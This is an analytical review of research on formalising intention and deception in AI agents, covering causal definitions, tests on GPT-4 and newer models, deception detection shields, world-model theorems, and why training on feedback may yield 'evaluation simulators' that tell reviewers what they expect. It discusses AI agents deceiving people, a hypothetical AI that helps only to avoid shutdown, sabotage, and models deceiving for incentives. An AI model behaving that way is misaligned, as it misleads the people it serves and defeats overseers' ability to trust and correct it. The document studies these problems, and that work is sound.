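The formula does not solve the case of the mouse at the black hole either, though Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that it might. The best and the random result are the same there, so the score is zero divided by zero. We can also learn little about current systems from the scores, because the models date from early 2025 or before and the researchers left out reasoning models, which kept inventing the environment's replies.

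An agent that has a goal may still fail to reach it, either because it lacks skill or because it acts sensibly on a mistaken picture of its surroundings. Arghal and colleagues looked for the second cause in GPT-OSS-20B by training a small network, called a probe, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activations. The probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly and usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the reconstructed one.

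This suggests that many of the errors came from an imprecise map rather than weak pursuit of the goal. The figure is less striking than it looks, because two of the four directions in an open grid often lead towards the goal. Even a random move therefore has a fair chance of being right on some slightly different map. In mazes, where usually only one direction is right, the share was 37.4%.

The reconstructed map and the model's moves could vary together without the map causing the moves, like the sand and the reward in the first maze. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes using interventions to test whether a system has a mechanism that stores a goal or only appears to have a goal. Arghal and colleagues tried a preliminary intervention on the map, replacing some of the model's activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal stood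 elsewhere. Changing a single layer at the points where the probe had read the map had no effect on the moves. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced the activations in every layer at once, and then only at the text of the grid or just before the model's answer.

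## The intention behind an action

An agent pursuing a goal causes many effects that it does not intend. If critics accused a platform of agitating its users on purpose, the platform could reply that its recommender only pursues clicks and that the agitation is a side effect. Measuring how strongly the recommender pursues clicks would not settle the dispute, because both sides agree that it pursues them.

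In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward and colleagues define the intention with which an agent acts as the outcomes it was trying to bring about when it chose one action over another. They treat plans for the future and mental states as separate topics. Their definition applies to a structural causal influence model, which here represents the world as the agent believes it to be.

### Guaranteeing the outcome

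The definition of intention has three steps. In the first, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would have been just as good for it, had that action been certain to produce the same outcome. Suppose Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, Bob would have no reason to light the fire, so he intends the payment. If the car were going to burn anyway, he would still want the fire, so he does not intend to destroy the car, even if he knew the fire would destroy it.

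Lawyers call this direct intent. The law also recognises oblique intent, which covers side effects that a person foresees as almost certain but does not want. For example, someone who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance on it obliquely intends the deaths of the people on board. Ward and colleagues take this example from *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021). They leave oblique intent out of their own definition, so an agent may still be to blame for an outcome that it did not intend under that definition. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) adds oblique intent to two earlier formal definitions.

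The first test fails when an agent has more reasons to act than it needs. Alice gives to charity to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction. Suppose each benefit is worth 2 to her and the donation costs 3, so donating leaves her 3 better off. If she were certain to get any one of the benefits without donating, keeping the money would leave her only 2 better off, so she would still donate. By the first test, she therefore intends none of the three, which can't be right.

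The second step allows an outcome to be part of a larger set. Certainty of any two benefits makes keeping the money worth 4, which beats donating. No single benefit does this, so each pair is a minimal set, and each benefit belongs to at least one pair. Alice therefore intends all three. Donating also signs her up for a newsletter, but a pair works equally well without it, so she does not intend that. (If the donation cost 5, she would need all three benefits to justify it. Certainty of one would then be enough to change her mind, and the first step would have worked.)

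The third step excludes results that come about by luck. For example, a spy in an enemy navy sends signals to lead submarines into minefields. Sometimes the signal does not arrive and a submarine picks a direction at random. If it enters the minefield, the spy gets the desired result without causing it. Ward and colleagues therefore attach intentions to particular settings of the background factors, and they require the set of settings to be minimal too. If a submarine would have entered the minefield anyway, that case gives the spy no further reason to send the signal, so its setting is excluded.

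### The formal condition

Let π be the agent's policy and π̂ an alternative it could have followed. Choose a set of variables Y that includes the outcome in question and, for each variable, a set of settings, written together as W. The agent intends the outcome in a given setting if that setting belongs to the outcome's part of W and

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U(Y_π | W)]

provided that no smaller choice of Y or W satisfies the inequality. The left side is the utility the agent expects from its own policy. The right side is what it would expect from the alternative if, in the settings W, the variables Y took the values that its own policy would have given them.

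For the basic recommender, π is the inflammatory post, with 0.54 expected clicks, and π̂ is the calm post, with 0.46. The settings are the ten user types, each a tenth of the users. Only the inflammatory post agitates types 3 to 8. Holding one of these types agitated under the calm post as well adds 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 clicks to the calm post. Doing this for two types raises the calm post to 0.52, still below 0.54, and doing it for three raises it to 0.55.

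Any three of the six types therefore form a minimal set. Each of the six belongs to such a set, so the recommender intends to agitate users of all six types. It does not intend to agitate types 1 and 2, because the calm post agitates them too and holding their agitation fixed changes nothing. So of the eight users in ten that it agitates, it agitates six on purpose, and the platform's defence works only for the other two. The recommender can act for the sake of agitating those six without being able to identify them.

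The result depends on the alternative, which comes from a "reference set" that the analyst chooses. In Ward and colleagues' example, a recommender always shows addictive content but would do just as well by matching its users' tastes for comedy or drama. Compared with that alternative, the condition holds before anything is fixed, so the recommender has no intention. If the alternative is always showing comedy, however, the recommender intends to make the drama-lovers watch.

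### Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version

The first two steps come from *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), which also explains why the reference set matters. Suppose someone takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative was no job, he intended both results. If everyone expected him to take another job that paid the same and would have pleased his parents, he intended only to impress his girlfriend.

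Their definition has two parts. An agent intends to affect a variable if fixing that variable, possibly together with others, would remove the agent's reason to act. The agent then intends to bring about whichever possible value of the variable is best for it. The second part handles cases such as a doctor who operates on a patient with lung cancer, and the patient dies. The doctor intended to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend to bring about the death.

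Defining intention by the best possible value can give the wrong result when the agent cannot bring that value about. Suppose a recommender earns one point for each hour a user watches. Interested users watch for an hour, but some users fall asleep with the app running, which counts as eight hours. The recommender can affect whether people watch, but not whether they fall asleep. Since eight hours is the best possible value, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the recommender intends only the eight hours. Ward and colleagues point out that this is backwards. When the definition includes settings, the recommender intends the hour that it persuades someone to watch, but not the sleepers' eight hours, as in the lucky submarine example.

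The two definitions also describe slightly different things. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the basic recommender intends to agitate every user, including the types who stay calm. This is a sensible description of what the recommender was trying to do. Ward and colleagues' definition identifies which results the recommender brought about on purpose.

Both versions wrongly imply that a student who studies for an exam intends to get good grades but not the job they will get her. The grades and the job are each worth 10 to her, and studying subtracts 1, so studying is worth 19. If the grades were certain, the job would follow and not studying would be worth 20, so she would not study. She therefore intends the grades. If only the job were certain, not studying would be worth 10, so she would still study. The grades and the job together are not a minimal set, because the grades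 alone are enough to change her decision, so the job does not count as intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner report this flaw in their own definition, and the minimality condition in Ward and colleagues' version produces the same result.

They fix this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that the grades bring. The accomplishment and the job then form a minimal set, and she intends both. They accept that intentions depend on the choice of variables. For example, in one version of the trolley problem, someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop, where it hits a man and stops before reaching five others. That person intended only to hit the man if the model has separate variables for the hit and his death, but intended to kill him if a single variable covers both.

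The recommender's intention can disappear in the same way. Suppose the inflammatory post gets the extra 0.1 clicks instead of the calm one, so it scores 0.64 and the calm post 0.36. Fixing agitation in all six types raises the calm post only to 0.54, still below the inflammatory post's score. The recommender then no longer intends the agitation, although agitation accounts for 0.18 of the 0.28 clicks it gains. Adding a variable for whatever else makes the inflammatory post attractive would restore the intention. Anyone who wants to rule out an intention should therefore check that the model includes the agent's other reasons.

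### Intention, cause and incentive

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. A setting where the alternative would have led to the same outcome would not belong to a minimal set, because fixing the outcome there would change nothing.

Whether an agent intends an outcome depends on the agent's own model. In an old philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car from nerves, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis causes the death he wanted, but he does not intend it, because in his model the pedestrian and the uncle are different people.

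The proof shows that the outcome would not have happened but for the decision, which is a stronger condition than actual causation. This has an awkward consequence when the outcome would have happened anyway. In a case from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Jones poisons Smith, but if he had not, a man named Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith. Suppose Jones is certain of this. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner hold, as most people would, that Jones still intends to kill Smith. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, he does not intentionally cause the death, because Smith dies whatever Jones does. The same would be true of an AI agent that sabotages a test when it knows that a second agent would otherwise do so.

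Ward and colleagues also prove that intention has the same graphical test as the instrumental control incentive, and that the test is again sound and complete. A designer who removes every path from the decision to utility through a variable therefore removes both the intention and the incentive for that variable.

When such a path exists, an agent can have an instrumental control incentive on a variable without intending the value its action produces. In the earlier case where agitation adds only 0.01 clicks, the optimal recommender shows the calm post and still has an instrumental control incentive on agitation, but it does not intend the level of agitation that the calm post produces. If agitation were fixed at that level, the inflammatory post would get only 0.302 clicks, against 0.402 for the calm one. The recommender would still choose the calm post, so keeping users calm is not part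 of its reason for choosing it.

### Inferring intention from behaviour

All this requires the agent's utility and its model of the world, which nobody can simply look up. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second definition that uses only behaviour. They describe a system by a policy oracle Γ, which assigns to each intervention on the environment the policy that the system would adopt in response. In the unaltered environment M, that policy is π. The system behaviourally intends the outcomes of Y in the settings W if

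Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M with Y fixed as under π in W)

and, again, no smaller choice of Y or W will do. Put simply, make certain of an outcome and see whether the system still does what it did before.

They prove that this matches the original, "subjective" definition under two assumptions. The system must be robustly optimal, meaning that it adopts a policy with the highest possible expected utility under every intervention. It must also choose π over the alternative only when π is strictly better, so that it does not continue a pointless action. Fixing Y at the values that π produces leaves the utility of π unchanged, so an optimal system would drop π only if the alternative now did at least as well. For the recommender, guaranteeing agitation in three of the six types raises the calm post's expected utility to 0.55, and an optimal recommender switches to it.

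Robust optimality is a strong requirement. A system that doesn't detect the change, or that stopped learning when training ended, may behave as before whatever its reasons were. A system that reacts to an irrelevant feature of the change will seem to have an intention it lacks. An agent that has more reasons than it needs, like Alice, will still act when the experimenter guarantees only one of the outcomes it wants. Ward and colleagues concede that nobody can test every combination of outcomes in practice.

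Some agents may be too simple for the subjective definition to apply. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) discusses Antony Duff's legal account, in which a person intends a result if they want it, believe their act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. An agent trained without any model of its environment learns which actions lead to rewards, and one could perhaps say it wants whatever it gets rewards for. It is much less clear whether it believes anything about the consequences of its actions.

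### CoinRun and GPT-4

Ward and colleagues illustrated the behavioural test on older systems. The first was an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When experimenters in an earlier study put a coin directly in front of the agent, it kept going to the end of the level. Ward and colleagues concluded that the agent did not intend to get the coin, or at least that the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, did change course for a coin in front of it, so by their test it intended to get it.

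The two agents do differ, in the same way as the two sand-and-grass agents. I am less sure that this difference shows intention as defined. The agent still has to get a coin that is within easy reach, so the experiment did not make the outcome certain. The second agent was also applying one fixed policy to a new observation, which on Kenton and colleagues' account is not adaptation by the agent alone.

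The other demonstrations used GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin unless the user was allergic. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to seek help.

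In a second scenario, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit until the user mentioned a banana, and then it stopped. When the user mentioned an apple instead, it kept hinting, which shows that not just any mention of fruit changes its behaviour. They also told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It then steered the user towards "monkey" and moved on once the user had said it, as one would expect if it intended "monkey" as a means to "banana".

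Each of these examples is a single conversation, and Ward and colleagues judged by eye whether the meaning of a reply had changed. They present the conversations as demonstrations and acknowledge the difficulties, which one further conversation illustrates.

### The translation request

A user asked GPT-4 to translate into English a French text that contained instructions for making an explosive, and it did. The researchers then repeated the request with an added sentence, in which the user named the explosive and claimed to know already how to make it. GPT-4 refused. Applied mechanically, the test gives the absurd result that GPT-4 intended to teach the user how to make the explosive, because its behaviour changed when the added sentence made it certain that the user already knew.

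Ward and colleagues suggest two explanations. The added sentence may have changed the model's beliefs. Perhaps GPT-4 had not connected the French text with the explosive until the user named it, just as Louis had not connected the pedestrian with his uncle. In that case, it did not intend to teach the user anything dangerous. Alternatively, the sentence may have changed the model's goals. GPT-4 may have known what the text was and put helpfulness first, then given priority to avoiding harm once the user explicitly mentioned the explosive. In that case, they think the first translation may have been intentional.

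Under both explanations, the edit did something other than fix an outcome. The definition requires an intervention that sets only the user's knowledge, but a sentence in a prompt is also evidence about the user, the text and what kind of reply is appropriate. The aspirin example raises the same doubt, because a user who mentions an ambulance also seems to be already handling the emergency properly.

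More prompts would help to distinguish the explanations. A researcher could name the explosive in one conversation without claiming to know anything, and in another claim to know what the text says without naming the explosive. If the model refuses only in the first, the name was responsible. To test whether the model had recognised the text at the start, the researcher could ask it in a separate conversation what the text describes.

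How a model refuses is also informative, although the definition does not take this into account. A model that wanted the user to have the knowledge, and learned that the user already had it, might say that a translation was unnecessary. GPT-4 instead said that it could not help. The behavioural test shows only that the policy changed, and only the assumption of optimality guarantees that it changed for the right reason.

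### Deception

Intention is one part of deception, a term researchers often use loosely. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) cites a review of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games, 39% of which gave no formal definition of deception.

*A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) gives an early causal account of deception that does not refer to intention. In its example, an AI may or may not share human preferences, and a human can shut it down. An AI that does not share them gains 1 by not helping and loses 1 by helping, but it also gains 10 if it stays on and loses 10 if the human shuts it down. It therefore helps to avoid being shut down, and scores 9 instead of −9. It has an incentive to deceive because it influences the human only through what the human does not know, and the human would act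 differently if they knew the truth. The account also covers an AI that misleads people as a side effect of making accurate predictions.

A year later, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, put intention at the centre. A signaller S deceives a target T about a proposition if three conditions hold:

1. S intends to bring about T's decision.
2. T believes the proposition, and it is false.
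3. S does not believe it.

Belief is also defined by behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition was true, and would have acted differently if it had known the proposition was false.

In their main example, S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S can defend or retreat, and T sees S's choice and then decides whether to attack. T wants to attack only a weak opponent. S gains 2 if T does not attack, and 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak. T attacks only when S retreats.

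| Signaller's policy | If strong | If weak | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Honest: defend if strong, retreat if weak | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Honest, but T is certain not to attack | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

S does best by always defending. If T were certain not to attack, S would do better by being honest, so S defends in order to prevent the attack. When S is weak, T acts as though S were strong, but would have attacked if it had known S was weak. The third condition also holds, because S defends whether it is strong or weak and so does not act on a belief that it is strong.

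The conditions exclude two kinds of innocent error. A submarine that truthfully reports the position of a minefield over a noisy channel may mislead its partner, but it does not intend to. A tennis umpire who wrongly calls a ball in intends the player to accept the call, but believes the call is correct.

The treatment of belief is the weaker part. T counts as believing that S is strong when it is only acting on a 90% chance that S is strong, and by the same test S has no belief about its own type, even though it can see it. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that an all-or-nothing notion of belief may measure deception less precisely than a graded one, and that behaviour may not reveal an agent's beliefs and intentions.

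In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) turned the definition into a program that checks, for every possible setting of a game, whether the signaller's policy meets all the conditions. They used it as a "shield" during training. The signaller starts with a policy known to be honest and moves to a better one only if the program detects no deception in it. They compared this with a path-specific objective, which removes the signaller's influence on the target's decision during training.

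In the game of strength and weakness, an unrestricted signaller learned to deceive, while the shield and the path-specific objective both produced the best honest policy. In the second game, the target bets on a number that only the signaller can see, and one time in ten the signaller would gain more from a wrong bet. The shield again produced the best honest policy, because it checks for deceptive intention and so let the signaller go on informing the target. The path-specific objective bans all influence on the target. Since the signaller could score only by informing the target, this left it with nothing to learn.

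Sahbane and colleagues note that anyone could solve these one-step games by hand. The check also needs the full model of the game, a fixed policy for the target and an honest policy to start from. Going through every setting would soon become impractical in larger games.

The third condition raises a further problem with language models, because it may be unclear whether there is anything for the model to believe. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model must secretly choose one of ten numbered options and then answer yes-or-no questions about it. The experimenters write the model's early answers themselves and probe the model at six points in the game. The prompt states the secret option in one version of the experiment but not in the basic version. If the model never settled on an option, there is no hidden fact that a later answer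 about "its choice" could contradict.

### Tests on recent models

Newer studies vary a model's reasons on a much larger scale, but few of them make an outcome certain and see what changes. Some use "intention" to mean something else. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) calculates a "deceptive intention score" for ordinary prompts, which is zero for a model that answers honestly or guesses at random. Most of the models it covers have nonzero scores. GPT-4.1 and o3-mini tend to conceal things, while o4-mini tends to make them up. The score can show a consistent tendency like this, but it cannot distinguish deception that serves a purpose from a habit that serves none.

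Giving a model a reason to act comes closer to identifying its intention. *DecepEval* (2026) places models in tasks with tools and adds conditions such as an incentive, pressure or an opportunity to deceive. Every condition increased deception in all nine models, which include Claude Opus 5 and versions of GPT-5.6. Incentives had the largest effect in eight of the nine. This suggests that the models deceive partly for what they stand to gain, but an incentive in a prompt, like the sentence in the translation request, may also change how a model interprets the task.

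*The Point of No Return* (2026) uses situations in which a model could gain by deceiving, although no one asks it to. In one, a guide earns a fee for each instruction and so has a reason to prolong the route. The study labels the model's conduct as honest or deceptive and locates the point in the model's reasoning at which deception becomes likely. One could test the intention behind a long route by promising the guide the same total fee for any route. If the guide then gave shorter directions, that would show it had been prolonging the route for the money.

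*Instrumental Choices* (2026) comes closest to that design. It measures how often agents take steps that would be useful for almost any goal. Agents took such steps in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two versions of each task permit such a step, but it helps the agent in only one of them. The rate was 7.6 percentage points lower where the step did not help, a difference of about 16 runs in 210. Because both versions permit the step, the difference is probably due to its usefulness.

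This design removes the benefit of the step, while the other supplies the benefit in advance. In both, an agent that takes the step for the benefit should stop taking it. The comparison pools models that behaved very differently. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took such a step in any version, so the experiment had no action of theirs to test for intention.

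## What behaviour reveals about an agent's own model of the world

An agent acts on its own model of what causes what, and an analyst with a different model can misread its reasons. Ward and colleagues give the example of Louis, who ran over his uncle without recognising him. They draw an objective causal model of the world as it is and a subjective one of the world as Louis believes it to be. An investigator with only the objective model would probably conclude that Louis killed his uncle on purpose.

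Suppose an agent is told to free disk space and leave the backups alone, and it empties a folder that is really a link to the backups. An analyst who knows about the link might conclude that the agent destroyed the backups to make room, but the agent may have thought it was clearing an unrelated folder. To test this, the analyst could restore the disk and run the task again with a note about where the link leads. If the agent now leaves the folder alone, it more likely deleted the backups out of ignorance than out of disregard for its instructions.

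That experiment tests only one belief, but two theorems show that the choices of a sufficiently competent agent can reveal far more, up to a complete model of its surroundings. Both proofs rely on finding the point at which the agent switches from one choice to another.

### A belief read from a change of mind

Suppose an AI system in a factory decides whether to ship or scrap each part without inspecting it. Shipping a sound part earns 1, shipping a cracked part loses 4, and scrapping earns nothing. The analyst knows these payoffs and wants to find p, the probability of a crack when the cooling fan is off.

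The analyst sets up a lottery and tells the agent the odds. With probability q, the fan is off and the part comes off the line as usual. Otherwise, someone swaps the part for a sound one. Shipping is then worth

(1 − q) + q × [(1 − p) − 4p] = 1 − 5pq

An optimal agent ships the part when q is below 1/(5p) and scraps it when q is above that. If the agent switches from shipping to scrapping at q = 0.5, then p is 0.4.

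With the fan on, the agent may ship the part at every value of q. If so, the analyst swaps in a cracked part instead, and the agent's decision changes at q = 0.8/(1 − p). A change at 0.84 means that p is about 0.05. Since the two probabilities differ, the agent's choices reflect a causal arrow from the fan to the cracks, even though nobody asked it about the fan.

### Agents that adapt to new environments

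Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, turn this method into a general proof. If an agent chooses optimally under enough changes to its environment, its choices determine the causal graph and the probabilities of everything upstream of its utility. They assume the following:

- The agent makes a single decision, which affects its utility but none of the environment variables that its utility depends on. Classifying images fits this, but steering a robot does not.
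- No single policy is best in every possible environment. Otherwise the agent could succeed while knowing nothing about the one it is in.
- The analyst knows the utility function and has a list of the environment's variables that includes every common cause.
- The agent knows what has changed, and it does well after every "local" intervention and every lottery over such interventions. A local intervention fixes, shifts or flips a variable without looking at any other variable.

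The result holds for almost all environments, and the exceptions are finely tuned. For example, a variable that changes only how widely the utility varies, and not its average, does not affect the agent's choices.

To extract the model, the analyst starts with the direct causes of the utility and works upstream. At each stage, the analyst fixes the other variables, finds the lottery at which the agent changes its decision, and solves for the one unknown probability. The analyst then changes the fixed variables one at a time to find which of them are direct causes. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a forum post, gives the intuition that an agent must account for whatever affects its utility, whatever affects those things, and so on, to keep control of its utility despite disturbances.

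Real agents are not optimal, so Richens and Everitt also prove a version for agents with limited "regret", the amount by which an agent's expected utility falls short of the best possible. If the factory agent's regret can be as high as 0.1, a change of decision at q = 0.5 shows only that p is between 0.36 and 0.44. In general, the error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small, and the recovered graph omits the weakest causal links. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find low-regret policies for any utility function.

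For example, a doctor might move to a ward where all the patients have had a particular treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI that adapted equally well would need the same knowledge.

The agent's choices under many different interventions are experimental data, so this result doesn't conflict with the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, under which observations alone almost never determine the effects of interventions. Surprisingly, the responses of a single variable, the decision, are enough to recover relations between variables that the agent may never observe.

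The theorem also implies that if the training data are compatible with two different causal graphs, no method can guarantee a robust agent from those data alone. The agent that followed the floor in the sand-and-grass maze had a similar problem, because its two training layouts never separated the floor from the reward.

The assumptions are demanding, but Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would still reveal part of the model. They also expect that the restriction to decisions that do not affect the environment mainly simplifies the proof. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* credits Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) with a partial extension to agents whose actions change the environment.

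### Agents that pursue many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) vary the goal instead of the environment. Their environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. The agent can reach every state from every other and sees which state it is in. It receives a goal, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", and follows a deterministic policy.

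A goal can be a sequence of steps or a choice between sequences, and its depth n is the number of steps in the longest one. The agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent on every goal up to that depth. Its policy then determines every transition probability P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with probability 0.3 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.007 at depth 10,001. At depth 10,001, the error is at most 0.02 even for an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as it could.

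The analyst extracts the agent's world model by giving it either-or goals. Suppose each press of a button opens a door with probability 0.3, but the analyst doesn't know this probability. The analyst tells the agent to press the button ten times, with the goal that either it first touches a red panel and the door opens at most r times, or it first touches a blue panel and the door opens more than r times. The agent can't affect how often the door opens, so it can only choose which panel to touch.

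With r = 2, the chance of at most two openings is 0.38, and an optimal agent touches blue. With r = 3, the chance of at most three is 0.65, and the agent touches red. The switch between r = 2 and r = 3 shows that the door's probability is between about 0.26 and 0.36. With 1,000 presses, the range would narrow to about a tenth of a percentage point.

The theorem has no useful counterpart for agents whose goals extend only to the next step. Their choices show at most which action is best, and Richens and colleagues prove that this information puts no meaningful bound on any transition probability.

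They tested the extraction in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At every depth, their agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's central assumption. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agent learned to handle deeper goals. This is encouraging, though the environment was tiny.

**Randomness and hidden states.** *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or see only part of their environment. For agents that act partly at random, the theorem requires a success rate above half the best possible. Without this requirement, an agent could toss a coin between red and blue every time, and its choices would reveal nothing about its model of the world.

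Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for an agent that does not randomise. The analyst can have the agent choose between betting that the door opens once and betting that it fails to open a given number of times in a row. If the door opens with probability 0.30, an optimal agent prefers three failures (probability 0.34) to one opening, but prefers one opening to four failures (0.24). These two choices alone put the probability of opening between 0.28 and 0.32.

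Cifuentes points out that the theorem, when extended to hidden states, holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals refer to the real states, so the agent can achieve one without noticing. After its first choice, it can do no better than move at random, and the only knowledge it needs is which of two events is more likely. Saying that such an agent "contains a world model" therefore means much less than it seems to. The result might not hold if the goals referred to what the agent observes, or if slow success counted for less.

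An agent needs more knowledge to handle new environments than to handle new goals. Suppose that pressing a switch makes a lamp and a bell come on at the same moment. An agent can use the switch to get light or sound without knowing whether the lamp triggers the bell or the bell triggers the lamp. It needs to know which triggers which only if someone unplugs one of them.

| | Changing environments (2024) | Changing goals (2025) |
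|---|---|---|
| Agent's actions | do not alter the environment | steer the environment |
| Analyst must know | the variables and the utility function | the states, the actions and each goal |
| Analyst recovers | causal graph and probabilities upstream of the utility | probability of each next state after each action |
| Analyst may miss | weak causal links | rare transitions, and causal order among simultaneous events |

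### What the theorems leave open

Both theorems show only that someone with the agent's complete policy could calculate the model. They don't show where in a network the model is, or whether the agent uses it to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal would contain a world model in this sense. A network's activations must carry the information too, since they determine the policy, but finding it there requires other methods, such as intervening on the activations. Those methods may also find knowledge that the theorems don't cover, because an agent can know a lot about its environment and still plan badly.

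Both theorems are about agents that succeed, which excludes Louis, and they recover how the environment actually works. To recover what an agent believes, the analyst can instead assume that it acts almost optimally according to its own model. Richens and colleagues note that their algorithm then returns that subjective model with the same accuracy. A factory agent that wrongly thought the fan made no difference would change its choice at the same odds whether the fan was on or off, and the analyst would learn of its mistake.

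An older theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage also gives a way to infer beliefs from choices, by finding a probability model and a utility function under which the choices are optimal. Richens and colleagues object that such a fit is no evidence of what an agent has learned, because one can also fit a model to an agent that acts at random. They instead assume that the agent succeeds at many goals, which experimenters can measure.

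The analyst still needs the right payoffs, because the same choice can reflect either a belief that cracks are frequent or a strong dislike of them. If the factory agent treats a cracked part as a loss of 9 instead of 4, shipping is worth 1 − 10pq, and a change of mind at q = 0.5 means that p is 0.2 instead of 0.4.

### Asking the agent

If a system can talk, asking it what it knows would be much easier than running thousands of lotteries. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which Everitt and Richens co-wrote, examines whether training can produce an agent that answers honestly. Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed this problem in 2021.

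The developers train an agent to answer questions about the variables in a causal influence diagram. Some of these variables are "latent", meaning the developers cannot observe them. In one example, the agent reads weather reports that give temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and the developers ask it whether the sun was shining. They cannot reward the agent for answering correctly, because they don't know the answer. In the diagram, no arrow runs from sunshine to the agent's utility.

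An answer is truthful if it matches the objective model, and honest if it is the most probable value in the agent's subjective model, given what the agent observes. A football referee who relies on a linesman's mistaken report makes a call that is honest but not truthful. So does a referee who overrules a correct report because he wrongly believes the linesman took a bribe.

For a capable enough agent, honesty and truthfulness can coincide. By the 2024 theorem, an agent that does well under every change of environment has an almost correct model. If its observations are also enough to settle the question, its honest answer, which is its best guess, is true. This suggests that developers could reward true answers, but someone would have to judge which answers are true.

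Suppose an agent has to label programs as correct or faulty, and a human reviewer judges its labels. Ten programs in a hundred contain a type of bug that the reviewer always misses. An honest agent that spots all these bugs gets 90 rewards, while one that predicts the reviewer's opinion gets 100. The paper calls the second kind of agent an evaluation simulator, and proves that every optimal agent is one if the evaluator makes mistakes the agent can learn to predict. If the mistakes are random, an honest agent may still get the most reward.

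The main theorem covers a more favourable case, in which the evaluator makes no mistakes during training. It has three conditions:

- The training objective rewards answers that match the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator is always right in the training situations but wrong in at least one situation outside them.
- The training strategy is "indifferent" between agents that perform optimally in training, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

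Training may then produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof compares two goals, saying what is true and saying what the evaluator will think is true. The same answers satisfy both goals throughout training, but different answers satisfy them afterwards. The sand-and-grass maze has the same structure, where the reward corresponds to the truth and the floor to the evaluator's opinion.

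The theorem shows that a guarantee is impossible, but it doesn't estimate how often training would go wrong, and it depends heavily on the third condition. The paper's abstract makes the broader claim that no strategy relying only on feedback about behaviour can provide a guarantee. But a learning algorithm might tend to produce honest agents for some other reason, perhaps because learning the facts is simpler than learning both the facts and a reviewer's blind spots. The definition of indifference accounts for this only by assuming that the developers don't know of any such tendency.

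Several other assumptions make the developers' task easier than in practice. The agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, every question refers clearly to one of them, and the agent never misperceives its inputs. The evaluator reasons from a correct model of the world and reports its best guess. The impossibility result is stronger because it holds even under these assumptions. The results about capable agents and predictable mistakes also require the restrictions of the 2024 theorem, but the main theorem does not.

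Economists have long used scoring rules, which pay forecasters according to how well their stated probabilities match events, so that honesty earns the most. According to the paper, these rules don't solve this problem because they require someone to find out what happened and then pay. They work on a forecaster who already wants the payment, but developers want an agent that remains honest in use, when no reward depends on its answer.

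### Why the results are compatible

The world-model theorems imply that a capable agent's knowledge is reflected in its behaviour, while the 2026 theorem shows that training on behaviour does not guarantee honest reports of that knowledge. The results are consistent because an evaluation simulator also has an accurate model of the world. That model includes the bug and the reviewer's failure to see it, but the simulator has no reason to mention the bug.

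The results differ in what they assume about goals. Richens and Everitt treat the utility function as known and fixed, and the 2025 theorem assumes that the agent pursues the goal it receives. The 2026 paper considers cases where training leaves the goal uncertain. If the simulator called a faulty program correct, an analyst who assumed that the simulator's goal was to tell the truth would infer that it had missed the bug. As in the factory example, assuming the wrong utility function leads to the wrong conclusion about what the agent believes. Bellot and colleagues allow an agent's goal to differ from the intended one, but, as the paper notes, only if the two remain correlated when the environment changes.

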